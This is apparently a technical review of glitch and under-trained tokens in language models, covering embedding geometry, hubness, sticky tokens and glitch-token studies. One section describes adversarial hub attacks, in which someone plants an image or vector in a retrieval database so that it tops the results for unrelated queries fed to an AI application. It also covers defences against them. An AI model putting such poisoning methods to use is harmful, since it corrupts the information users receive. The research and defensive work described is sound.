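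It is unclear why some of GPT-J's glitch tokens lie so close to the centroid of its input embeddings. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that these embeddings have an average length of about 2 and that their centroid is 1.718 from the origin, so the glitch tokens closest to the centroid must have lengths of roughly 1.7 to 1.8. But in an untied model, unread input vectors should be scattered in random directions around the origin, not gathered around a point far from it.

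The 28 tokens closest to the centroid all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it, about the spread expected of random vectors with 4,096 dimensions. GPT-J may have learned one vector that it adds to every input embedding, so that an unread token's embedding is this vector plus a small random remainder. This explanation is a guess, which checkpoints from GPT-J's training would help to test.

### Long vectors in GPT-2

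*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that rare tokens can have long vectors. It examines which tokens each part of GPT-2 small is associated with, and finds that tokens with long output embeddings could distort the results.

GPT-2's last layer normalization adds a learned bias vector $b$ to every hidden state. This adds $u_i \cdot b$ to token $i$'s logit in every context, where $u_i$ is the token's output embedding. A negative value makes the token less likely everywhere. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this value tends to be more negative for longer output embeddings. Many of the longest embeddings belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, although some glitch tokens have short ones.

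Lengthening a token's vector is useful in GPT-2 because the model has no separate bias for each token. If the vector points partly away from $b$, doubling its length doubles the reduction in the token's logit. GPT-J and Phi-2 have a learned bias for each token in the output layer, so they can make a token unlikely without lengthening its vector.

Yamagiwa and colleagues used a token's ID as a proxy for its frequency, since BPE creates frequent tokens first. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect. Its rank correlation with token counts in nine billion tokens of OpenWebText was −0.725, and it can't distinguish tokens that never appear from rare ones.

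Yamagiwa and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.518 between a token's vector and the centroid. Together with the mean distance of 3.39 from the centroid, this puts the centroid about 2 from the origin and the average vector length at about 4. The vector of a token only 1.54 from the centroid, such as " TheNitrome", is therefore at most 3.6 long, which is shorter than average. The comment on the 2023 post describes a similar split, in which some of the rarest tokens had tiny output vectors, measured from the centroid, while others had long ones.

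Rare tokens can have short vectors in OLMo v1.7 and long ones in GPT-2 because the two models' embeddings differ. OLMo v1.7's input embeddings are untied and decay at every step, while GPT-2's are tied and reflect the token's role in prediction. Among GPT-2 small's rare tokens, those that occur occasionally in fixed contexts seem to have the longest vectors. The optimizer also matters, since Coupled Adam reversed the relation between rarity and length.

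### A narrow cone or a displaced cloud

Gao and colleagues described the whole set of embeddings as a narrow cone, but Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) argued in *Too Much in Common* that the embeddings form a cloud, spread nearly evenly in all directions around a centre that has moved away from the origin.

The positive cosine similarities behind the cone description can't settle the question, because a displaced cloud produces them too. If the centroid is at distance $m$ from the origin and the tokens are spread evenly around it at distance $s$, the similarity between two tokens is about $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, by the same reasoning as for unseen tokens. In GPT-J, with $m = 1.718$ and $s = 1$, this is about 0.75. A typical token's vector is then about 30 degrees from the centroid's direction, so the cloud looks like a cone from the origin.

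Subtracting the centroid from every vector leaves an even cloud with no preferred direction, but a cone of long and short vectors is still stretched along its axis. In GPT-2 small, subtraction reduced the average similarity to the centroid's direction from 0.518 to −0.005. This is weak evidence for an even cloud, because the centred vectors average to zero by construction. After centring, longer vectors still tended to have more negative dot products with $b$, which would not happen in an evenly spread cloud. GPT-2 small's cloud is therefore displaced and also somewhat uneven, in a way that is related to token frequency.

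In GPT-J, all but about 1,500 of the 50,257 token embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. This doesn't prove that the embeddings are spread evenly, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space lie at nearly equal distances from any fixed point, according to a comment quoted in *Mapping the semantic void*.

The experiments with Coupled Adam suggest that the displacement of the whole cloud causes most of the similarity between embeddings. Coupled Adam nearly removed the displacement in the 125-million-parameter model. If displacement were the only cause of similarity, the average cosine would fall from about 0.67 to 0.001. Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the larger Pythia models have nearly isotropic embeddings, so a transformer need not have a strong displacement. Even in a displaced cloud, unseen tokens can form a tight group because they share a direction that other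 tokens lack.

### Estimating exposure from vector length

If training changes a vector's length, the length may indicate how often the token appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 256 single-byte tokens, which a byte-level tokenizer uses when it has no token for a whole character. They focused on the 128 "high" bytes, which occur only as parts of characters outside basic English text. The developers had not published the models' training data, so Zhang and colleagues made and compared two estimates.

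The first estimate came from tokenizing 540 MB of public text in 33 languages and weighting the counts by a plausible mixture of training data. The second estimate for a given byte was the median frequency, in the same text, of ordinary tokens whose input embeddings were about as long as the byte's.

The lengths identified unseen bytes very well. In all four models, the high bytes with unusually short vectors were exactly the 13 that valid UTF-8 never contains. The bytes F1, F2 and F3 did not occur in the 540 MB sample either, but their vectors were as long as those of trained tokens. These bytes are valid but very rare, so they probably occurred in the models' much larger training data.

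Estimates of how often the models had seen the other high bytes were much less reliable. The table gives the median number of occurrences per million tokens for the high bytes found in the sample.

| Model | Estimate from text | Estimate from vector length |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 41 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 0.4 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 93 | 1.5 |

The last two estimates are too low by factors of about 50 and 60 because length does not always rise with frequency. In Qwen3.5-9B, the median length peaks at 0.96 for tokens that occur about six times per million and falls to 0.79 for the most frequent ones. A length of 0.9 can therefore belong to a fairly rare token or a very common one, and the method's estimate tends to be too low because the vocabulary contains far more of the rare ones. Qwen3.8-27B uses the same vocabulary, but its peak is at about 180 occurrences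 per million, so the tokenizer doesn't determine where the peak occurs. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash shows no peak in the observed range.

Even below the peak, length is a coarse measure of frequency. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises only from 0.78 to 1.11 while frequency increases about 30,000-fold. The close agreement for MiniMax is between medians, so it doesn't show that the method works for individual bytes. Output embeddings are no more consistent. Among the high bytes, their length had a rank correlation with frequency of 0.55 in both Qwen models and 0.64 in MiniCPM5-2B, but only 0.06 in MiniMax.

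The estimates from text are also uncertain because they depend on an assumed mixture of languages. For Qwen3.8-27B, giving 10% of the mixture to less common languages roughly tripled the share of high bytes.

A vector can also have the length of a well-trained one without being useful in every context. With Qwen3.8's tokenizer, the 128 high-byte tokens make up 45% of the tokens in Amharic text but only 0.003% in Russian. The model learned their vectors mostly from text other than Amharic, such as rare Chinese characters, emoji and Korean syllables.

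## Tokens that are near neighbours of too many others

Researchers often judge how a model represents a token by listing the tokens with the closest vectors. In many embedding matrices, the same few tokens appear in thousands of these lists, even when they are unrelated to the token in question. The vectors of these tokens are called hubs. Rare tokens are obvious candidates because many of them lie near the centroid or the origin, but whether they are hubs depends on which vectors a researcher compares and how.

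### Counting neighbours

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, defined hubness by a count. $N_k(x)$ is the number of vectors that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Every vector has exactly $k$ neighbours, so the average of $N_k$ is always $k$, and only the spread of the counts can vary. Radovanović and colleagues measured the spread by its skewness,

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{E\left[(N_k-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

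where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. The skewness is zero for symmetric counts and positive when a few vectors have very high ones.

In a set made up of the four corners of a square and a fifth point just off its middle, the fifth point is the nearest neighbour of all four corners, so its $N_1$ is 4. The corner closest to it has an $N_1$ of 1, the other three have 0, and the skewness of the five values is 1.29.

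The skewness of random data rises with the number of dimensions. These figures are for 10,000 random points, Euclidean distance and $k = 5$. The last column gives the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean.

| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data | Correlation with distance from the mean, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
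| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

*GICDM* (2026) measures the imbalance more directly, using the share of points that appear in no neighbour list and how far the counts of the top 1% exceed the average. In the mildest case it compares, photographs encoded by the image model DINOv2 in 1,024 dimensions, 10% of points appeared in no list of five neighbours, and the top 1% appeared more than four times as often as the average point.

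### Why points near the centre become hubs

In standard normal data with 100 dimensions, points lie about 10 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so two typical points are about $\sqrt{10^2+10^2} = 14.1$ apart. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre, at 8.6, is about $\sqrt{10^2+8.6^2} = 13.2$ from a typical point.

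That advantage is large enough to matter because the point has it over nearly all other points at once, and distances between points vary by only about 0.9. By a rough calculation, in a sample of 10,000, the closer point appears in about 40 lists of five nearest neighbours, while a point at the typical distance appears in one or two. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normal data, this advantage in average distance keeps growing with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough. In very few dimensions, geometry also limits the counts. On a flat surface, for example, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five others.

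Real data usually form clusters. In most of the 50 data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, hubs lay near the centre of a cluster more reliably than near the overall mean. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data really use.

Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same few glitch tokens nearest to the centres of their k-means groups, probably because those tokens lie near the centroid of all the token embeddings. A group's centre is an average of many vectors, so it tends to lie closer to the centroid than the group's members do. A token near the centroid can therefore be closer to the group's centre than any member is.

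### Euclidean distance, cosine and dot product

The choice of measure decides which vectors can become hubs. The squared Euclidean distance from a query $q$ to a candidate $v$ is

$$\lVert q-v\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot v$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the nearest candidate is the one with the largest $q\cdot v - \tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$. Euclidean distance therefore penalizes long vectors. The dot product has no such penalty, and cosine similarity ignores length altogether. For a query of length 10, the three measures can each pick a different winner:

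| Candidate | Length | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short vector | 1 | 0.1 | **9.9** | 1 |
| Related token | 10 | **0.4** | 11.0 | 40 |
| Long vector | 30 | 0.2 | 29.7 | **60** |

Short vectors tend to become hubs under Euclidean distance, and long vectors under the dot product. Under cosine similarity, only a vector's direction can make it a hub. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used cosine similarity on normally distributed data centred on the origin, where no direction is more central than another. But token embeddings are often shifted away from the origin in a common direction, and a vector that points in that direction has an above-average cosine similarity to most of the others.

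### Hubs among word vectors

Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, showed how hubs spoil a search for translations. They fitted a linear map from English to Italian word vectors using 5,000 word pairs. Then they mapped 1,500 other English words and searched 200,000 Italian vectors for the nearest to each, which for "backwardness" was "11/09/2002". The strongest hub appeared in at least 40 of the mapped words' lists of 20 nearest neighbours. When they searched from the correct Italian vectors instead, no word appeared in more than 11 lists.

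Dinu and colleagues described the strongest hubs as mostly "garbage" low-frequency words, such as "blockmonthoff", but the top ten also included "and". They left open why mapping makes hubness worse. A likely reason is that regression pulls its predictions towards the mean, so the mapped vectors crowd around the centre, where they are closest to the words already there. In *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (2015), Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues proved for a simple model of the data that mapping in the opposite direction, from the labels to the items that need labelling, reduces hubness. It also improved accuracy in their tests on translation and image labelling.

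### Frequent tokens are the hubs of prediction

A language model makes a similar comparison when it scores its whole vocabulary against a hidden state. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) asked whether high dimensionality distorts that comparison too. They treated $1-p(y \mid x)$ as the distance between a context $x$ and a token $y$. Distances concentrate, or become nearly equal, if their variance becomes negligible relative to the square of their mean as the number of dimensions grows.

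For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, the probabilities sum to 1, so the mean distance is $1-1/v$ in any number of dimensions. The variance is the average of $(p-1/v)^2$ over tokens and contexts. It approaches zero only if the model's predictions approach a uniform distribution in every context. Training does the opposite, so these distances don't concentrate.

The proof doesn't rule out hubs with other causes, and Nielsen and colleagues found many. They ran five models of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 short contexts from each of three text collections and listed the ten most probable next tokens for each context. They counted a token as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists. Each model had about 500 hubs on each collection, and the strongest appeared in more than 11,000 lists.

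These hubs were frequent tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the newline. A hub's count had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with its frequency in the collection that supplied the contexts. For Pythia on text from the Pile, the correlation was 0.71 with frequencies from the Pile but only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books, so the model's hubs depend on the kind of text. When Pythia's top prediction for Pile text was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Suppressing these hubs would probably make the predictions worse.

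### When rare tokens are hubs

Nielsen and colleagues then compared the output embeddings with each other, as a researcher looking for related tokens might. The table gives the number of lists that contain the strongest hub, with the number of hubs in brackets. The last column is based on a softmax of the dot products between tokens.

| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Softmax of dot products |
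|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 7,010 (219) | 480 (213) | 6,849 (82) |
| OLMo 7B | 16,758 (182) | 153 (2) | 416 (11) |
| OPT 6.7B | 49,567 (121) | 17,868 (131) | 15,035 (61) |
| Mistral 7B | 15,492 (92) | 5,908 (42) | 19,930 (72) |
| Llama 3 8B | 75,630 (154) | 9,633 (157) | 34,902 (115) |

By Euclidean distance, one token is among the ten nearest neighbours of 59% of the tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. The proof about predictions doesn't extend to comparisons between tokens, because the softmax of their dot products was almost uniform.

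Many of these hubs look like under-trained tokens. OPT's include its padding marker and "madeupword0000", and OLMo's include the fragments "remn", "glimp" and "taxp". Under cosine, Mistral's include code punctuation followed by a carriage return, the kind of string that makes up most of its under-trained tokens. Most of Pythia's Euclidean hubs never occur in a sample of the Pile, although they may occur elsewhere in Pythia's training data. No model had more than 219 hubs, so only a small fraction of rare tokens are hubs.

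Hubs appeared in OLMo, Mistral and Llama even though Euclidean distances between tokens did not concentrate, so high dimensionality can't be the whole explanation. A group of unusually short vectors would produce hubs. Two ordinary vectors of length $\rho$ are about $1.4\rho$ apart, but a vector near the origin is only about $\rho$ from each of them. An ordinary token's two nearest neighbours can therefore both be short vectors, at almost the same distance. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) found such groups in the input embeddings of most of the models he examined.

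Common estimates of intrinsic dimension use the ratios between a vector's distances to its nearest neighbours, so short vectors inflate these estimates. When Quemy removed the shortest 10% of vectors, one estimate fell by 41% to 90% in eight of eleven models. Removing a random 10% raised it slightly.

In GPT-2, 50 of the 97 tokens that Land and Bartolo's method confirmed as under-trained had vectors among the shortest 10%. That is about five times the share expected by chance, but the other 47 had longer vectors. Frequency is an even poorer guide to vector length. Rarer tokens tended to have shorter vectors in seven models, but in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the shortest vectors belonged to frequent tokens. In the two smallest Pythia models, the short vectors had moved as far from their starting values as the other vectors had, so most of them had been trained. A token's short vector is therefore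 a better sign that it is a Euclidean hub than its rarity is.

### Sticky tokens

Text-embedding models turn a whole sentence into one vector, which search systems then compare by cosine similarity. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, studied tokens that pull the similarity between sentences towards a fixed value. They defined $u$ as the average similarity between the model's vectors for single tokens. A token $t$ is sticky if, for every pair of sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$,

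$$\left|\,\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,\ s_2 \text{ with } n \text{ copies of } t) - u\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

The condition must hold whether the copies go at the beginning of the sentence, at the end or in random positions. Chen and colleagues used eight copies and chose a tolerance $\epsilon$ for each model. In sentence-t5-base, repeating the Romanian word "lucrarea" moves the similarity of almost any two sentences to about 0.8, which is roughly the model's $u$.

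Their detector works in four steps:

1. It keeps only sentence pairs whose similarity is below $u$.
2. It discards unreachable tokens and tokens that do not decode to valid text.
3. It scores the remaining tokens on five sentence pairs, by how much and how often they raise the similarity, and keeps the top 2%.
4. It tests those tokens against the definition on all the pairs from the first step.

Since every test pair starts below $u$, the detector never checks whether a token also pulls very similar sentences apart, as the definition requires.

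Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models, between 2 and 103 per model. About 7% were special tokens, such as padding and end-of-sequence markers, and about 22% contained characters outside the English alphabet. At least 70% were in neither group, including ordinary words such as "hello", "velvet" and "human". Chen and colleagues did not check the tokens against training counts, so their results only suggest a link to rarity.

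The damage from sticky tokens depends heavily on the model. On NFCorpus, a test of medical search, inserting them cut sentence-t5-base's score from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. The score of the larger UAE-Large-V1 barely changed with sticky tokens, from 37.6 to 37.8. In one clustering test, ordinary tokens harmed UAE-Large-V1 more than sticky ones did.

Chen and colleagues suspect that anisotropy makes sticky tokens possible, but did not test this. In sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens received unusually large attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes to the others. A sentence full of sticky tokens might behave like a hub because it is moderately similar to everything, but Chen and colleagues did not count its neighbours.

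### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the centroid from every vector. Each vector's average dot product with the whole set is then zero, so none is close to everything on average. Centring takes almost no compute, but it can't remove hubs near the centres of individual clusters, and it doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts every vector by the same amount.

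Scaling all vectors to the same length removes hubs caused by short vectors. In Quemy's tests, it usually worked about as well as deleting the short vectors, but it failed for GLM-4.7. That model has 485 near-zero vectors that all point the same way. After scaling, they form a tight cluster and are still the nearest neighbours of the tokens around them. The cosine column in Nielsen's comparison shows the effect of equal lengths. OLMo's hubs almost disappear, but OPT's strongest hub remains in 17,868 neighbour lists.

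Local scaling adjusts the distance between two vectors for how close each is to its own neighbours. One version divides the distance $d(x,y)$ by $\sqrt{r_x r_y}$, where $r_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose ordinary tokens are 14 apart, a group of short vectors lies 10 from each of them, and the short vectors are 1 apart. Then $r$ is 10 for an ordinary token and 1 for a short vector. The scaled distance is $14/\sqrt{10\times10} = 1.4$ between ordinary tokens but $10/\sqrt{10\times1} = 3.2$ between an ordinary token and a short vector, so the short vectors are no longer the ordinary tokens' nearest neighbours. Local scaling requires a neighbour search for every vector. An exact search over Llama 3's vocabulary computes about eight billion distances.

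Dinu and colleagues reversed the search instead. For each Italian word, they ranked all the mapped English words by similarity. They then translated each English query as the Italian word in whose ranking it placed highest. Only one English word can come first in a hub's ranking, so the hub loses most of its false matches. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7%, and "backwardness" was correctly translated as "arretratezza". The method needs many queries at once, so they mapped 20,000 additional English words.

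### Hubs made on purpose

Many AI applications search a database of vectors for material relevant to a user's question and pass the results to a language model. Anyone who can add a hub to the database can make it appear in the results for unrelated questions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, altered an image slightly so that it became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries. The strongest natural hub in the same collection was the top result for 102 queries.

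In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added vectors directly to a database, increasing the number it held by about 1%. Those near the overall centroid appeared in about 30% of top-ten results, and those near cluster centres in about 80%. This agrees with the 2010 finding that hubs in real data lie near cluster centres.

Corrections designed for natural hubs give only partial protection against planted ones. Zhang and colleagues tested query-bank normalization, which lowers the scores of items that match too many queries in a stored sample. It cut the share of queries for which the planted image ranked first from 85% to zero and slightly improved ordinary searches. But a hub aimed at one group of related queries still ranked first for 95% of them, because such queries are scarce in the stored sample. The system also has to repeat the calculation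 whenever someone adds an item. With a faster version, the general hub reached the top ten for 45% of queries, compared with 12% with the full version.

Li and colleagues found that corrections for hubness either reduced search accuracy substantially or offered little protection. Another defence is to detect the hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports a system that caught 90% of planted hubs while flagging only 0.2% of items, but the detection methods Li's team tried worked against only some versions of their attack.

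## What a model does when it reads an under-trained token

Users usually notice an under-trained token only when the model gives a wrong answer. The model looks up a vector that carries little meaning and has to infer the word from the rest of the prompt. How badly it fails depends on what information the vector still contains, how much the context narrows down the word, and whether the answer depends on the token.

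### From the lookup to the answer

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered appropriately. Without the space, the tokenizer turned "TheNitrome" into a single token, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

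The failure starts when the model looks up the token's embedding vector, which its layers have never learned to connect with a particular word. This is true both in untied models, where the vector is a remnant of its random starting value, and in tied models, where it has moved along with the vectors of other unseen tokens.

The layers then combine the vector with information from other positions. The other words in "Who founded the game studio TheNitrome?" narrow the topic to games, while those in "What does TheNitrome mean?" give almost no information about it. The model always produces a next token, even when no token has a high probability. A reply such as "I don't recognise this word" appears only if training has made it probable in such cases.

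Often the model substitutes another word. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) reports that in June 2023 GPT-4 treated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5, which has the same tokenizer, repeated it as "justice", so the substitute depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. In other cases the model ignores the token. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell "ContainerGap", it replied that the question contained no string. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because each piece of text it writes becomes context for the next. Mistral 7B repeated "enschapp" as "decesssessessessesspess".

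Some replies suggest that the token's vector holds part of the meaning. In 2025, GPT-5 was asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", and replied "ആളുകൾ", which means "people" in Malayalam. The language and spelling are wrong, but the meaning seems too close to be chance. Tang and colleagues describe a similar case from 2026, in which a model explained "fort awesome" as an icon library but "fortawesome", a single token, as a fort-building game. The model seems to have picked up "fort" and filled in the rest.

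### Failures of reading and of writing

To repeat a token, a model has to identify it from its input embedding and then give its output embedding the highest score. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. Suppose the hidden state correctly identifies the token and adds 6 to its logit, but training has pushed its output embedding so far away that the logit would otherwise be −15. The total is −9, so a common token with a logit of 2 is about 60,000 times as probable.

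Failing to write an under-trained token often does no harm, because the model can write the same string with several ordinary tokens. A test that compares the text of the reply will count this as a success, but Land and Bartolo's test won't, because it checks the probability of the token itself.

Other tasks, such as spelling a token or answering a question about it, require the model to read the token but not to produce it. Researchers can separately test whether the model can produce the token by giving it the same string split into smaller tokens and measuring the probability that it replies with the single token.

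Tang and colleagues provide good evidence that models fail to read glitch tokens properly. Without changing the models, they replaced glitch tokens in passages of about 200 tokens with smaller tokens that spell the same text, then measured the loss on the next 32 tokens. Those 32 tokens were the same in both versions and didn't include the glitch token, so trouble writing it can't explain the result. The loss fell in all ten models, by 3.8% on average. The effect is probably small because the rest of the passage supplies most of what the model needs to predict them.

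### The first catalogue

Li and colleagues compiled the first systematic catalogue of glitch tokens. They tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 13B, which together use three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks on it, and found 7,895. Their introduction, however, attributes this count to the repetition task alone.

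Three of the researchers then sorted the tokens by hand according to their appearance.

| Type of token | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words joined together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 8.0% | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letters that form no word | "davidjl" | 26.1% | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| No letters | ")((((" | 36.4% | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | "\GeneratedValue" | 16.9% | 34.8% | 1.9% |
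| At least one non-ASCII character | "réalis" | 12.6% | 8.4% | 45.6% |

They also sorted the models' replies. These are the shares for the repetition task; the examples come from several models.

| Reply | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | "]!=" became "]=!=" | 53.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| Repeats the question or asks for the string | "BundleOrNil" became "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 24.4% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
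| Misspelling | "romatic" became "romantic" | 12.8% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Unrelated answer | "abgerufen" became "gerichtet" | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Refusal | An insult became "Sorry, but I can not assist with that" | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The two classifications overlap. Li and colleagues use "random characters" only for tokens without letters, so GPT-4's high share partly reflects how many such tokens are in its vocabulary. GPT-4 could hardly have refused to repeat an insult without recognising it, so the refusal in the table isn't a reading failure.

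Replies to glitch tokens were also long, averaging 199 tokens compared with 59 for normal tokens, and at least one was abusive.

Many tokens in the catalogue are probably not under-trained. Llama 2 13B repeated "wurden", a common German verb form, as "werden", and GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy", a common English word. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens, averaged over the seven models, made up 3.4% of the tokens in Alpaca-52k, a set of instructions, and 2.1% in ShareGPT-52k, a set of chatbot conversations. They present these figures as evidence that the problem matters in practice, but such high shares also mean that some of the glitch tokens are common.

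A comparison of the two Llama 2 models supports the same conclusion. They share a tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, their training data, so each token should have appeared about equally often in training for both. Yet only 1,070 tokens were glitch tokens in both models, an overlap of 34%. Much of the difference between the two sets of glitch tokens must come from something other than exposure, such as how well each model spells and counts.

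### Signs inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared what happens inside a model when it reads glitch tokens and normal ones. They asked Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then randomly selected an equal number of normal tokens. While the model processed the prompts, they recorded the attention weights in every layer and values from its MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

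Attention weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were much more irregular. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the MLP values to two dimensions, normal tokens formed a dense cluster and glitch tokens were widely scattered. They measured the gap between the groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. This distance was larger in the later layers, from roughly layer 19 to the last layer, 31.

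Two other models gave similar results. In Qwen 7B, the attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. A weight near 1 means a position takes almost all its information from a single place. In Mistral 7B the difference was smaller, with typical weights of about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disturbance grows as it passes through the layers. That is plausible, but later layers also prepare the next token, so their values will differ between wrong and right answers whatever caused the error. The random sample of normal tokens was also not matched to the glitch tokens by script or type, so some of the difference may come from features such as punctuation. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the unusual values matter with an intervention that moved the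 MLP values towards their normal range and repaired an average of 50% of the glitch tokens across five models.

### Effects on ordinary tasks

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported how glitch tokens affect three tasks that are more practical than repeating or spelling isolated tokens. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 E4B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The table gives the average accuracy with the glitch token left whole and with the same text split into smaller tokens wherever they had found a suitable split.

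| Task | Token left whole | Text re-split |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete a function that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| All three | 45.2% | 67.8% |

The model failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens and passed all three for the other 29%. If failures in the three tasks were unrelated, it would have passed all three for only about 9% of tokens, so the failures cluster on particular tokens.

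Tang and colleagues report no comparable results for normal tokens, so we can't attribute every error to the glitch tokens. Some of the items may be hard anyway. For example, one of Qwen's glitch tokens is "rastructure", and a question about something with that name may have no good answer. The second column partly substitutes for a control, because it uses the same text divided into different tokens. It suggests that the division accounts for at least 23 of the 55 percentage points of error, and possibly more, since Tang and colleagues had suitable splits for only 78% to 90% of the tokens.

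The damage seems mostly limited to the token itself. In a separate test with three models, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into sentences and asked about the ordinary words around them. The models answered 89.4% of these questions correctly, and re-splitting the glitch tokens changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Re-splitting also made little difference on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Across ten models, it altered the input in 489 cases and changed whether the answer was correct in only seven of them, so most benchmark questions evidently don't depend on the glitch token they contain.

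### How to tell whether a token is to blame

A strange reply to an unusual string is weak evidence of an under-trained token, because there are other possible causes. Long strings are hard to copy, language models are often poor at counting letters, and any model can give an odd answer to a vague prompt.

The most direct test of whether a token causes a failure is to re-split it, so that the model gets the same characters in the same prompt as different tokens. If the model then handles them correctly, neither the wording nor the difficulty of the string can explain the failure. The test works best for repetition and questions about meaning. Improvement in spelling or counting is weak evidence of poor training, because splitting even a well-trained word into letters makes those tasks easier. Across ten models, Tang's method repaired an average of 82% of the tokens that failed the repetition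 task.

To show that a single token fails because it is under-trained, researchers need evidence that it rarely appeared in training, either from counts in the training data or from vectors that resemble those of known untrained tokens. They should also compare it with well-trained tokens of the same length, script and type.

Changing how often a model sees the token in training would give stronger evidence still. Comparing models that share a tokenizer but not their training data, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, is a rough version of this test. A cleaner experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with text containing the token and one without it. If only the model trained without that text failed, the lack of training would be the cause.

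### Claude Opus 5 and other lookalikes

In late July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre replies to the message "see the below" followed by a dash. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes replies that looked like other people's prompts, and Tang and colleagues cite it as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. But the post suggests instead that Claude was treating the message as an unfinished text and continuing it. Claude wrote a proof when the prompt was changed to "see the math proof below".

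*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports tests of a related trigger in about 1,370 calls to the model. In Markdown, a common format for simple documents, "##" begins a heading and "---" draws a dividing line. Sent alone, they produced replies averaging 1,849 and 1,326 tokens, often complete stories or essays. When sent "--", which has no such function in Markdown, the model correctly said that the message seemed empty, in replies averaging 96 tokens. The HTML code for a dividing line did not act as a trigger either.

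In another test, the prompt was the opening of a document, cut off after "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories", which turn "post" into longer names such as "post_title". The model had therefore read the user's last characters correctly and continued from them, whereas a model that misreads a token loses this information.

The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) also affected how the model responded to "---". Without one, the model wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With "You are a helpful assistant", it wrote one in 9 of 12. With a system prompt describing a chat with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote none in 24 attempts. That prompt didn't explain what "---" meant, but it did establish that the message was part of a conversation.

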